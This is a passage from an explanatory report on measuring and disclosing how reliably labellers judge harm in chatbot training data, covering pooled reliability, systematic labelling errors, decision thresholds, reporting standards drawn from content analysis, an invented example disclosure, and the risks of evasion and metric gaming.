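If the errors really are scattered, a team can average them out. The Spearman-Brown formula, published in 1910, predicts how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one labeller's ratings, the average of n labellers' ratings has a reliability of

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula treats each rating as a part that labellers share plus noise specific to one labeller. Averaging n ratings does not change the shared part, but it divides the variance of the noise by n.

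| Reliability of one labeller | Three labellers | Five | Ten | Labellers needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 42 |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula to n = 4 × (1 − r) / r and rounding up. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models draw, uses a similar rule to decide how many ratings to collect. It cites a set of human drawings for which one person's creativity rating had a reliability of 0.39 and the average of eight people's ratings had a reliability of 0.84.

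The bottom row shows the psychiatrists' figure for whether a chatbot kept proper boundaries. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 on that factor alone would take 15,120 ratings across the 360 responses they rated. Pooling ratings is therefore a realistic fix for moderate noise but not for severe disagreement.

A pooled reliability of 0.80 also means something different from an alpha of 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that the reliability of an average doesn't show how far the individual observers agree. If r is 0.40, two people still apply the codebook quite differently, however stable the average of ten may be. The formula is only approximate for yes/no labels, and it applies to averages, so a majority vote will usually be somewhat less reliable.

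The formula assumes that labellers are interchangeable, which is doubtful when they are models from different companies. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used five model judges and treated the formula's prediction as an upper bound, because adding judges doesn't remove consistent differences between model families.

Collecting several labels per response isn't always the best use of a budget. Thirty thousand labels could cover 6,000 responses five times or 30,000 responses once, and a classifier can average out scattered mistakes across similar responses. Oschatz and colleagues recommend using one labeller per document or a majority vote. They warn against keeping only the documents on which everyone agrees, because the remaining cases are easy and make a classifier look better than it is. In their simulations with an alpha of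 0.4 and mistakes that labellers shared, filtering this way raised the measured F1 by an average of 0.15 to 0.20 above the true value.

### Why pooling can't fix a shared misreading

The Spearman-Brown formula counts everything that labellers share as reliable, including their mistakes. Suppose 25% of the variation in one person's ratings reflects how harmful the responses are, 15% reflects how rude they are, because everyone has misread the codebook in the same way, and 60% is individual noise. The reliability of one labeller is then 0.40. If rudeness is unrelated to harmfulness, adding labellers has this effect:

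| Labellers | Reliability | Variation due to harmfulness | Due to the shared misreading | Due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

Adding labellers makes the average a better measure of both harm and rudeness. With unlimited labellers, reliability would be perfect, but more than a third of the variation in the averages would still come from labellers mistaking rudeness for harm. A reward model trained on those averages would have a clear signal to penalise rude but harmless answers.

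A more varied group of labellers can help if their biases differ. Oschatz and colleagues found in simulations that biases in different directions did less damage than random errors at every level of alpha, while biases that everyone shared lowered accuracy without lowering agreement. They suggest hiding the author of a post from labellers, and recruiting people with different politics if the current group seems to lean one way. Krippendorff similarly wants enough labellers to reflect the range of people who will depend on the data, and warns that choosing close acquaintances inflates agreement. But even a varied group will make the same mistakes if the codebook is wrong.

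### When the disagreement is the result

Both the strict view and the case for pooling treat disagreement among labelers as error. But disagreement isn't error when the labels are meant to record what a community thinks, and a low alpha is then part of the finding.

People can use this view to excuse a vague codebook. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed much of the disagreement that had looked like a difference in values. A team should call a question contested only after it has written a clear rule and found that careful people still object to the rule.

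Opinion labels also have to meet a standard, which is that a second sample from the same population should produce about the same proportion of people who object. Small samples are too variable for that. If 18% of people object to a response, a random group of ten will contain no objectors about 14% of the time and four or more about 9% of the time. Even with 100 people, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points. Few developers can afford to ask that many people about every response, so they may have to estimate the proportion for a type of response instead.

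### Choosing a standard for each use

The three views are more compatible than they seem. A low alpha is a good reason to inspect the codebook, scattered errors do limited damage if there are enough labels, and an opinion shouldn't count as a mistake. An alpha of 0.80 is therefore best used as a threshold for investigating further, since labels can be useful below it and wrong above it.

How strict to be depends on what the labels are for. The minimums below are judgments, not experimental results.

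| Use | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|
| Measuring how common harm is | An alpha of 0.80 to identify harmful responses consistently, plus error rates measured separately for each group being compared |
| Filtering training data | An alpha of about 0.67, and no dialect or topic that loses far more harmless text than others |
| Training a classifier | Scattered errors are tolerable in plentiful training labels, but the test labels should reach 0.80 |
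| Optimising a chatbot | A pooled reliability of 0.80, plus an expert check within each important topic and dialect |

Labels used for optimisation need the most protection from systematic errors, because optimisation amplifies those errors. Labels used to measure a rate need to be accurate, because false alarms inflate the total when harm is rare, and collecting more labels won't remove them.

The costs of the two kinds of mistake should determine how much evidence it takes to call a response harmful. Training should treat a response as harmful when the probability that it is harmful exceeds

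cost of a needless refusal / (cost of a needless refusal + cost of missed harm)

If missed harm is nine times as costly, the threshold is 10%. If the costs are equal, it is 50%.

The share of labellers who call a response harmful can differ greatly from the probability that it is harmful. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful and three labellers each judge 90% of harmful and safe responses correctly, with independent mistakes. If only one of the three says "harmful", the chance that the response is harmful is 0.6%. With two votes it is 32%, and with three it is 97%. Two votes would therefore be enough for bomb-making instructions, where missing a harmful response is very serious, but not for mild insults, where a needless refusal may be just as bad. This calculation makes sense only if there is a correct answer; when 18% of people find a joke demeaning, that doesn't mean there is an 18% chance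 that it is.

### From the result to an action

A team can then decide what to do with each category of harm in five steps:

1. Write down the use, the costs and the minimum reliability before labelling starts. Appen recommends this so that nobody can rationalise a disappointing result afterwards.
2. Decide whether the label applies a rule or records an opinion. An opinion label needs a good sample of people, and a minimum alpha doesn't apply to it.
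3. Calculate alpha for the category by itself, and compare the lower end of its 95% interval with the minimum. In *SurveyReview* (2026), a dataset of judgments about survey articles, the overall alpha was 0.74 but the figure for judgments of structure was 0.63.
4. Look for patterns in the disagreements, by direction, topic, dialect and labeller. Then have an expert relabel some of the items on which everyone agreed, since a shared mistake will show up only there.
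5. Choose an action from the table.

| What the team finds | Action |
|---|---|
| Reliability meets the minimum and the expert finds no pattern of mistakes | Train on the labels |
| Reliability is low, the rule is clear and the mistakes are scattered | Add labellers, using the formula to decide how many |
| Careful people read the same rule differently, or everyone makes the same mistake | Rewrite the rule and relabel with new people |
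| Labellers agree about one part of the category but not another | Split the category |
| People understand the rule and still disagree because of their values | Keep the distribution, or have the developer openly choose a policy |
| The errors follow a pattern that the team can't correct, or enough labellers would cost too much | Leave the category out of training |

A developer who leaves a category out can still address the harm by sending conversations in that category to human reviewers or blocking the worst of them with a narrow rule.

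If a team can't tell how much damage a suspected pattern of labeling mistakes would do, it could simulate the pattern, as Reidsma and Carletta suggest. The team could add the suspected mistakes to labels it trusts, then retrain a small model to see what changes.

### Threats and jokes

Two invented cases show how the procedure works. In the first, a developer wants to train a chatbot not to write threats against identifiable people. Two labellers judge 1,000 responses. Each marks 50 as threats, and they disagree on 26, which gives an alpha of 0.73. That passes the lower cut-off, and the formula gives an estimated pooled reliability above 0.80 for two labellers per response.

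But 18 of the 26 disagreements are about responses that quote somebody else's threat, a case the codebook doesn't cover. Adding labellers would only produce a more precise average of two readings of the rule. The team adds a sentence to the codebook that excludes quotations used to report or discuss a threat, and two new labellers use it to label 1,000 new responses. Each again marks 50, but they disagree on only ten. Alpha is now about 0.89, with the lower end of its interval at about 0.83. An expert checks labels the two agreed on for responses in several dialects and finds no pattern of mistakes, so the team trains on the labels.

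The second case is jokes that demean a social group. Alpha is 0.30, and under the formula, using ten labellers would raise the pooled reliability to 0.81. The team can afford ten and is tempted to hire them. But the disagreements are systematic. Labellers who belong to the group in the joke object far more often than others do, and they still object after the team has clarified the rule and asked everyone to look again.

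The team finds that labellers nearly always agree about jokes that use a slur or call for mistreatment, so it puts these in their own category. That category reaches an alpha of 0.84, passes the expert's check and goes into training. For the remaining jokes, the team keeps two separate figures: the proportion of the group's members who object and the proportion of everyone else who objects.

Before using those proportions in a reward model, the developer has to decide how many people must object to a joke, and which people, for it to count as unacceptable. Until then, it should leave the remaining jokes out of the reward, because averaging them in would set a policy that nobody had chosen.

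## What developers should report about their harm labels

A developer might leave demeaning jokes out of training, or train on threats because the labels have an alpha of 0.89. People outside the company can't check the reasons for either decision unless the developer publishes the evidence. Communication researchers have long asked one another for this sort of evidence but often leave it out of their own papers.

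### How well content analysts follow their own rules

*Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) examined 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998. Only 137 (69%) reported anything about reliability. Of those 137, 38% didn't give the size of the sample used to test agreement, 74% didn't explain how they resolved disagreements, and 86% didn't state how much training the labellers had. Only 56 of the 200 (28%) gave a reliability figure for any specific variable.

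*Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) covered 581 articles published in three leading journals between 1985 and 2010. About a quarter reported no reliability check. The table shows what the other 441 reported.

| What the article reported | Share of the 441 |
|---|---|
| The number of items in the agreement test | 64% |
| A coefficient that corrects for chance | 49% |
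| A random sample for the test, or a test on every item | 37% |
| Enough detail to repeat the sampling | 34% |
| A coefficient for every variable | 27% |

Reporting of coefficients improved over the 26 years, although one journal had fallen back almost to its starting level by the end. Researchers also became more likely to state how many items they had tested, but no more likely to explain how they chose those items or to choose them randomly. Lovejoy and colleagues suspect this is because textbooks give more advice about coefficients than about sampling. AI developers could easily do the same by publishing an alpha without explaining how they chose the items used to calculate it.

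These figures measure what researchers reported, which may be less than what they did. Lovejoy and colleagues write that a quarter of the articles "did not conduct a reliability check", but they recorded only whether an article reported one. They also counted a sample as random only if the article described it that way, so the true share may be above 37%. Lombard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unreported work may have been exemplary. An auditor who finds no alpha in a company's documents should therefore ask for it before concluding that nobody calculated one.

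Lombard and colleagues' own paper shows why detailed reporting is useful. They published four measures of agreement for each variable. For the variable recording whether an article dealt with radio, three of the measures are 1.00 but the fourth, alpha, is 0.67. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, possibly because the researchers used test versions of two programs. Readers can spot the mistake because the figures are side by side, and they could correct it if they also had the underlying counts.

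### From content analysis to harm labels

The table adapts the main reporting rules that Lacy and colleagues recommend.

| Communication research asks for | The equivalent for harm labels |
|---|---|
| A written protocol that other researchers can use | The codebook, with its version number and date |
| The number of coders, whether they worked independently and who supervised them | The same for people; for a model, its exact version, settings and full prompt |
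| The size of the reliability sample and how the researchers chose it | The same, plus whether the items came from the training data and whether the team oversampled harm |
| A coefficient for each variable | Alpha and its interval for each harm category, with the four counts behind them |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | How the team turned several labels into one, such as by a vote, an average or an expert's ruling |
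| Variables dropped because of low reliability | Harm categories left out of training, with their alphas |

Developers should report sample size as a number of items, because "a 10% sample" could mean 20 items or 20,000. Lovejoy and colleagues counted sample size as not reported if a study gave a percentage without a total.

Lacy and colleagues also want developers to report how they divided the work and whether they assigned items to labellers at random. If one unusually strict labeller handled all the medical conversations, the labels would make medical advice look more harmful than it is, and a reward model could learn to penalise the whole topic. Nobody could trace the problem to that labeller without a record of who labelled which conversations.

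Content analysts report the variables they drop so that others can learn from the failure. With harm labels, people who deploy the chatbot also need to know if the developer left a type of harm, such as demeaning jokes, out of the training reward.

Other researchers ask for more detail about the labellers and what they saw. Lombard and colleagues want reports to include the hours of training and whether the researchers did any of the labelling. James recommends describing labellers' backgrounds and how the team recruited them, and adds that a flat payment per item rewards speed over care. *Datasheet codebook for dataset annotation* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) lists questions for datasets of online abuse, including when the team collected the data and when it labelled them, what context the labellers had, and which items had low agreement and why. Both dates matter because a harmless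 phrase can become a coded insult between collection and labelling.

When a model does the labelling, its prompt deserves as much attention as the codebook. Lacy and colleagues point out that human coders learn some rules in conversation and may never write them down, whereas a computer program needs every rule in writing. A labelling model's prompt could therefore record the instructions more completely than a human codebook does. But outsiders can repeat the labelling only if they can run the same model, and Lacy and colleagues criticise secret commercial software for preventing this. A developer that uses a private model should at least keep the original labels so that an auditor can examine them.

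Training requires some information that a newspaper study doesn't:

- **The unit labelled:** a prompt, a response or a whole exchange.
- **Prevalence:** the share of harmful items, both in the agreement sample and in the training data.
- **Retest results:** how often people and models changed their own earlier labels.
- **Errors by group and topic:** separate figures for false alarms and missed harm, with the number of items behind each one.
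- **The accuracy of the reference labels:** the result of any check on them.
- **The route into training:** filtering data, training a safety classifier or training a reward model.

How a set of labels was used also determines which products a mistake in it can affect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A mistake in the labels used to train the shared model could affect both products, while a mistake in labels used only for Fable's extra safeguards would not affect Mythos. Developers should report which of these uses each set of labels had.

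### What developers disclose now

A system card is a company's description of a new model and its safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, while the section on monitorability (how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions) is more than 25 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months later, also has a section on data and training.

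A page or so leaves little room for a dozen facts about each kind of harm. OpenAI could publish these elsewhere, so the short section doesn't show that it neglects its labels. The card emphasizes testing the finished model, but some of those tests need harm labels too, so the same questions about codebooks and agreement apply to their results.

Training sections can also change little between models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training section of Anthropic's November card and those of earlier cards. If Anthropic had changed its definition of harassment between models, readers probably wouldn't learn of it from that section.

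Developers could keep a dated change log for their harm-label codebook, as OpenAI does for the GPT-6 Astra system card. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI logged that it had renamed and revised a section about models reasoning over how they will be graded, and that it had clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. Each entry in a codebook's log could give the date, the old rule, the new rule and the number of labels the team redid.

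A fixed list of items in every system card, with a separate figure for each harm, would make it easier to compare new cards with old ones and notice when a developer drops a disclosure or a model becomes less safe. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. The reviewers also found that the card reported declines in safety, including in how the model handles self-harm risks, but gave them little prominence under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

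Some papers omit basic facts such as sample size. *Paved with True Intents* gives the number of prompts behind its kappa of 0.55, so readers can work out a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.66, if safe and harmful labels were about equally common. Xiang and colleagues don't give the sample size for their kappa of 0.74, so readers can't do the same for it. The higher figure may well be the less certain of the two, and one more sentence giving the sample size would have let readers check.

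The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires only part of this information. Developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from and how they curated it, but the requirement doesn't mention agreement between labellers. Under a separate list, developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must document their labelling procedures. Both kinds of documentation are for regulators, so developers could comply without publishing any of these figures.

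### A filled-in report

The example below is invented, including the category, the labelling model and all the numbers. It covers one of the 12 harm categories that an imaginary developer used to train a chatbot.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Covert tracking, codebook version 2.3, 4 May 2026 |
| Definition | The response, read with its prompt, would make it materially easier to follow or monitor someone without their knowledge |
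| Training data | 60,000 exchanges about phones, vehicles and relationships |
| Human labellers | Two contractors who didn't write the codebook, had six hours of training, worked separately and received hourly pay |
| Agreement sample | 2,000 exchanges chosen at random from the 60,000 |
| Counts | Both said harmful: 176. Both said safe: 1,776. Only A said harmful: 27. Only B said harmful: 21 |
| Agreement | 97.6%; alpha 0.87 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.90). The team had set a minimum of 0.80 in advance |
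| Retest | After three weeks, A changed 4 of 200 labels and B changed 5 of 200 |
| Reference labels | A third labeller, who couldn't see the first two labels, settled the 48 disputes. The final labels marked 200 exchanges harmful (10%) |
| Expert check | An expert rejected 4 of 100 undisputed "harmful" labels and 1 of 400 undisputed "safe" labels |
| Labelling model | Sorter 4, April 2026 version, which labelled all 60,000 exchanges. The full prompt is in a restricted annex. Rewording it changed 3% of labels |
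| Model's errors | It flagged 180 of the 200 harmful exchanges and 36 of the 1,800 safe ones |
| False alarms by topic | Parents and children: 12 of 150. Everything else: 24 of 1,650 |
| Missed harm by topic | Requests presented as fiction: 12 of 60. Everything else: 8 of 140 |
| Corrections | People relabelled all 640 flagged exchanges about parents and children. The team removed all 4,100 exchanges presented as fiction |
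| Use in training | The remaining 55,900 labels trained a safety reward model |
| Dropped category | General invasion of privacy, alpha 0.52 after two rewrites |
| Not done | No measurement of errors by dialect or language |

This fits on about a page, and an outsider can use the four counts to recalculate alpha or any other agreement coefficient. They can also see that 36 of the model's 216 flags were wrong, or about one in six, and that it wrongly flagged 8% of safe exchanges about parents and children, compared with 1.5% of other safe exchanges. Without the correction, the chatbot might have learned to refuse ordinary questions about a child's phone.

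The report also exposes weaknesses in the developer's decisions. Relabelling only the flagged exchanges about parents and children removes false alarms but doesn't find harm the model missed. Leaving out fiction removes some bad labels, but the chatbot then has no examples of this harm in fictional requests, which people often use to disguise what they want. The estimate that the model missed 20% of harmful fictional requests comes from only 60 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 32%.

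The last row separates what the developer didn't do from what it didn't report. Publishing it is embarrassing, since false alarms in one dialect are a well-known problem with toxicity labels. But with this row, auditors don't have to guess, and customers know to test for the problem themselves.

### Evasion, cost and gaming

Publishing a codebook can help people get around it. An attacker who knows that a rule exempts threats quoted in order to report them can present a threat as a quotation. Cisco has withheld its detailed harm definitions, and publishing a set of worked examples about weapons would be riskier still. The objection is much weaker for the other items, since knowing that two labellers agreed on 1,952 of 2,000 exchanges, for example, doesn't help anyone do harm.

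Developers can deal with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public could get the short definition, the counts, the coefficients and the list of dropped categories. Vetted researchers could also see the full codebook and the labelling prompt. Auditors could examine individual labels, with codes in place of labellers' names. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a precedent for openly withholding part of a safety document, since it includes a section on the scope of its redactions.

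Error rates by topic are the hardest item to assign to a disclosure tier. In the invented report, customers could learn about a weakness from the row on fiction, but attackers could use the same row to target it. A developer could reasonably give that row to auditors first and publish it after fixing the problem, provided there is a deadline. Without one, the developer could withhold the row indefinitely by saying the problem isn't fixed yet. Tiered disclosure also lets the developer decide what is too dangerous to publish, and it may be tempted to withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

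The cost of this reporting is modest for a large company. The invented report required about 4,950 human judgments: 4,000 for the agreement test, 48 to settle disputes, 400 for the retest and 500 for the expert. Lambert estimates a dollar or more per judgment, so the category would cost about $5,000 or more, plus extra for the expert's time. Twelve categories would cost $60,000 or more, though some could share the same exchanges. A developer that follows good practice will already have collected most of these labels and only has to write up the results.

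Even $5,000 may be too much for a university team. Small teams can test fewer items and report the wider interval that results. If they also release their individual labels, other people can do some of the analysis. Leading companies may worry less about the expense than about rivals learning how they train their models, or a plaintiff's lawyer quoting their error rate for self-harm. Those are real risks to the companies, but they aren't reasons to think the public would be better off without the figures.

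The most serious objection to publishing an agreement coefficient is that developers could game it. A developer could raise percent agreement by adding categories that labellers hardly ever use, as Lombard and colleagues warn, or hide an unreliable category in an average. It could also test agreement on obvious cases, or keep drawing new samples until one passes. Reporting separate counts for each category prevents the first two tricks. To catch the other two, someone has to check how the developer chose the sample and how many times it ran the test.

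An outside auditor could draw a random sample from the training data and have new labellers apply the codebook to it. A small sample is enough to detect a high error rate. If 10% of the labels on a topic are wrong, a random sample of 50 labels will almost certainly include at least one mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the auditor needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance of finding one. Both calculations assume that the new labellers recognise the mistakes in their sample. They will miss mistakes in the codebook, so an audit also needs checks by experts and by people from the groups that the labels may treat unfairly.

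The auditor's independence also matters, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one and decide which data to hand over. Lovejoy and colleagues want journal editors and reviewers, who can refuse a paper with no reliability figures, to enforce the standards, but system cards have no editor. Unless a regulator or a large customer insists on the figures, a developer can publish them only for its best categories.
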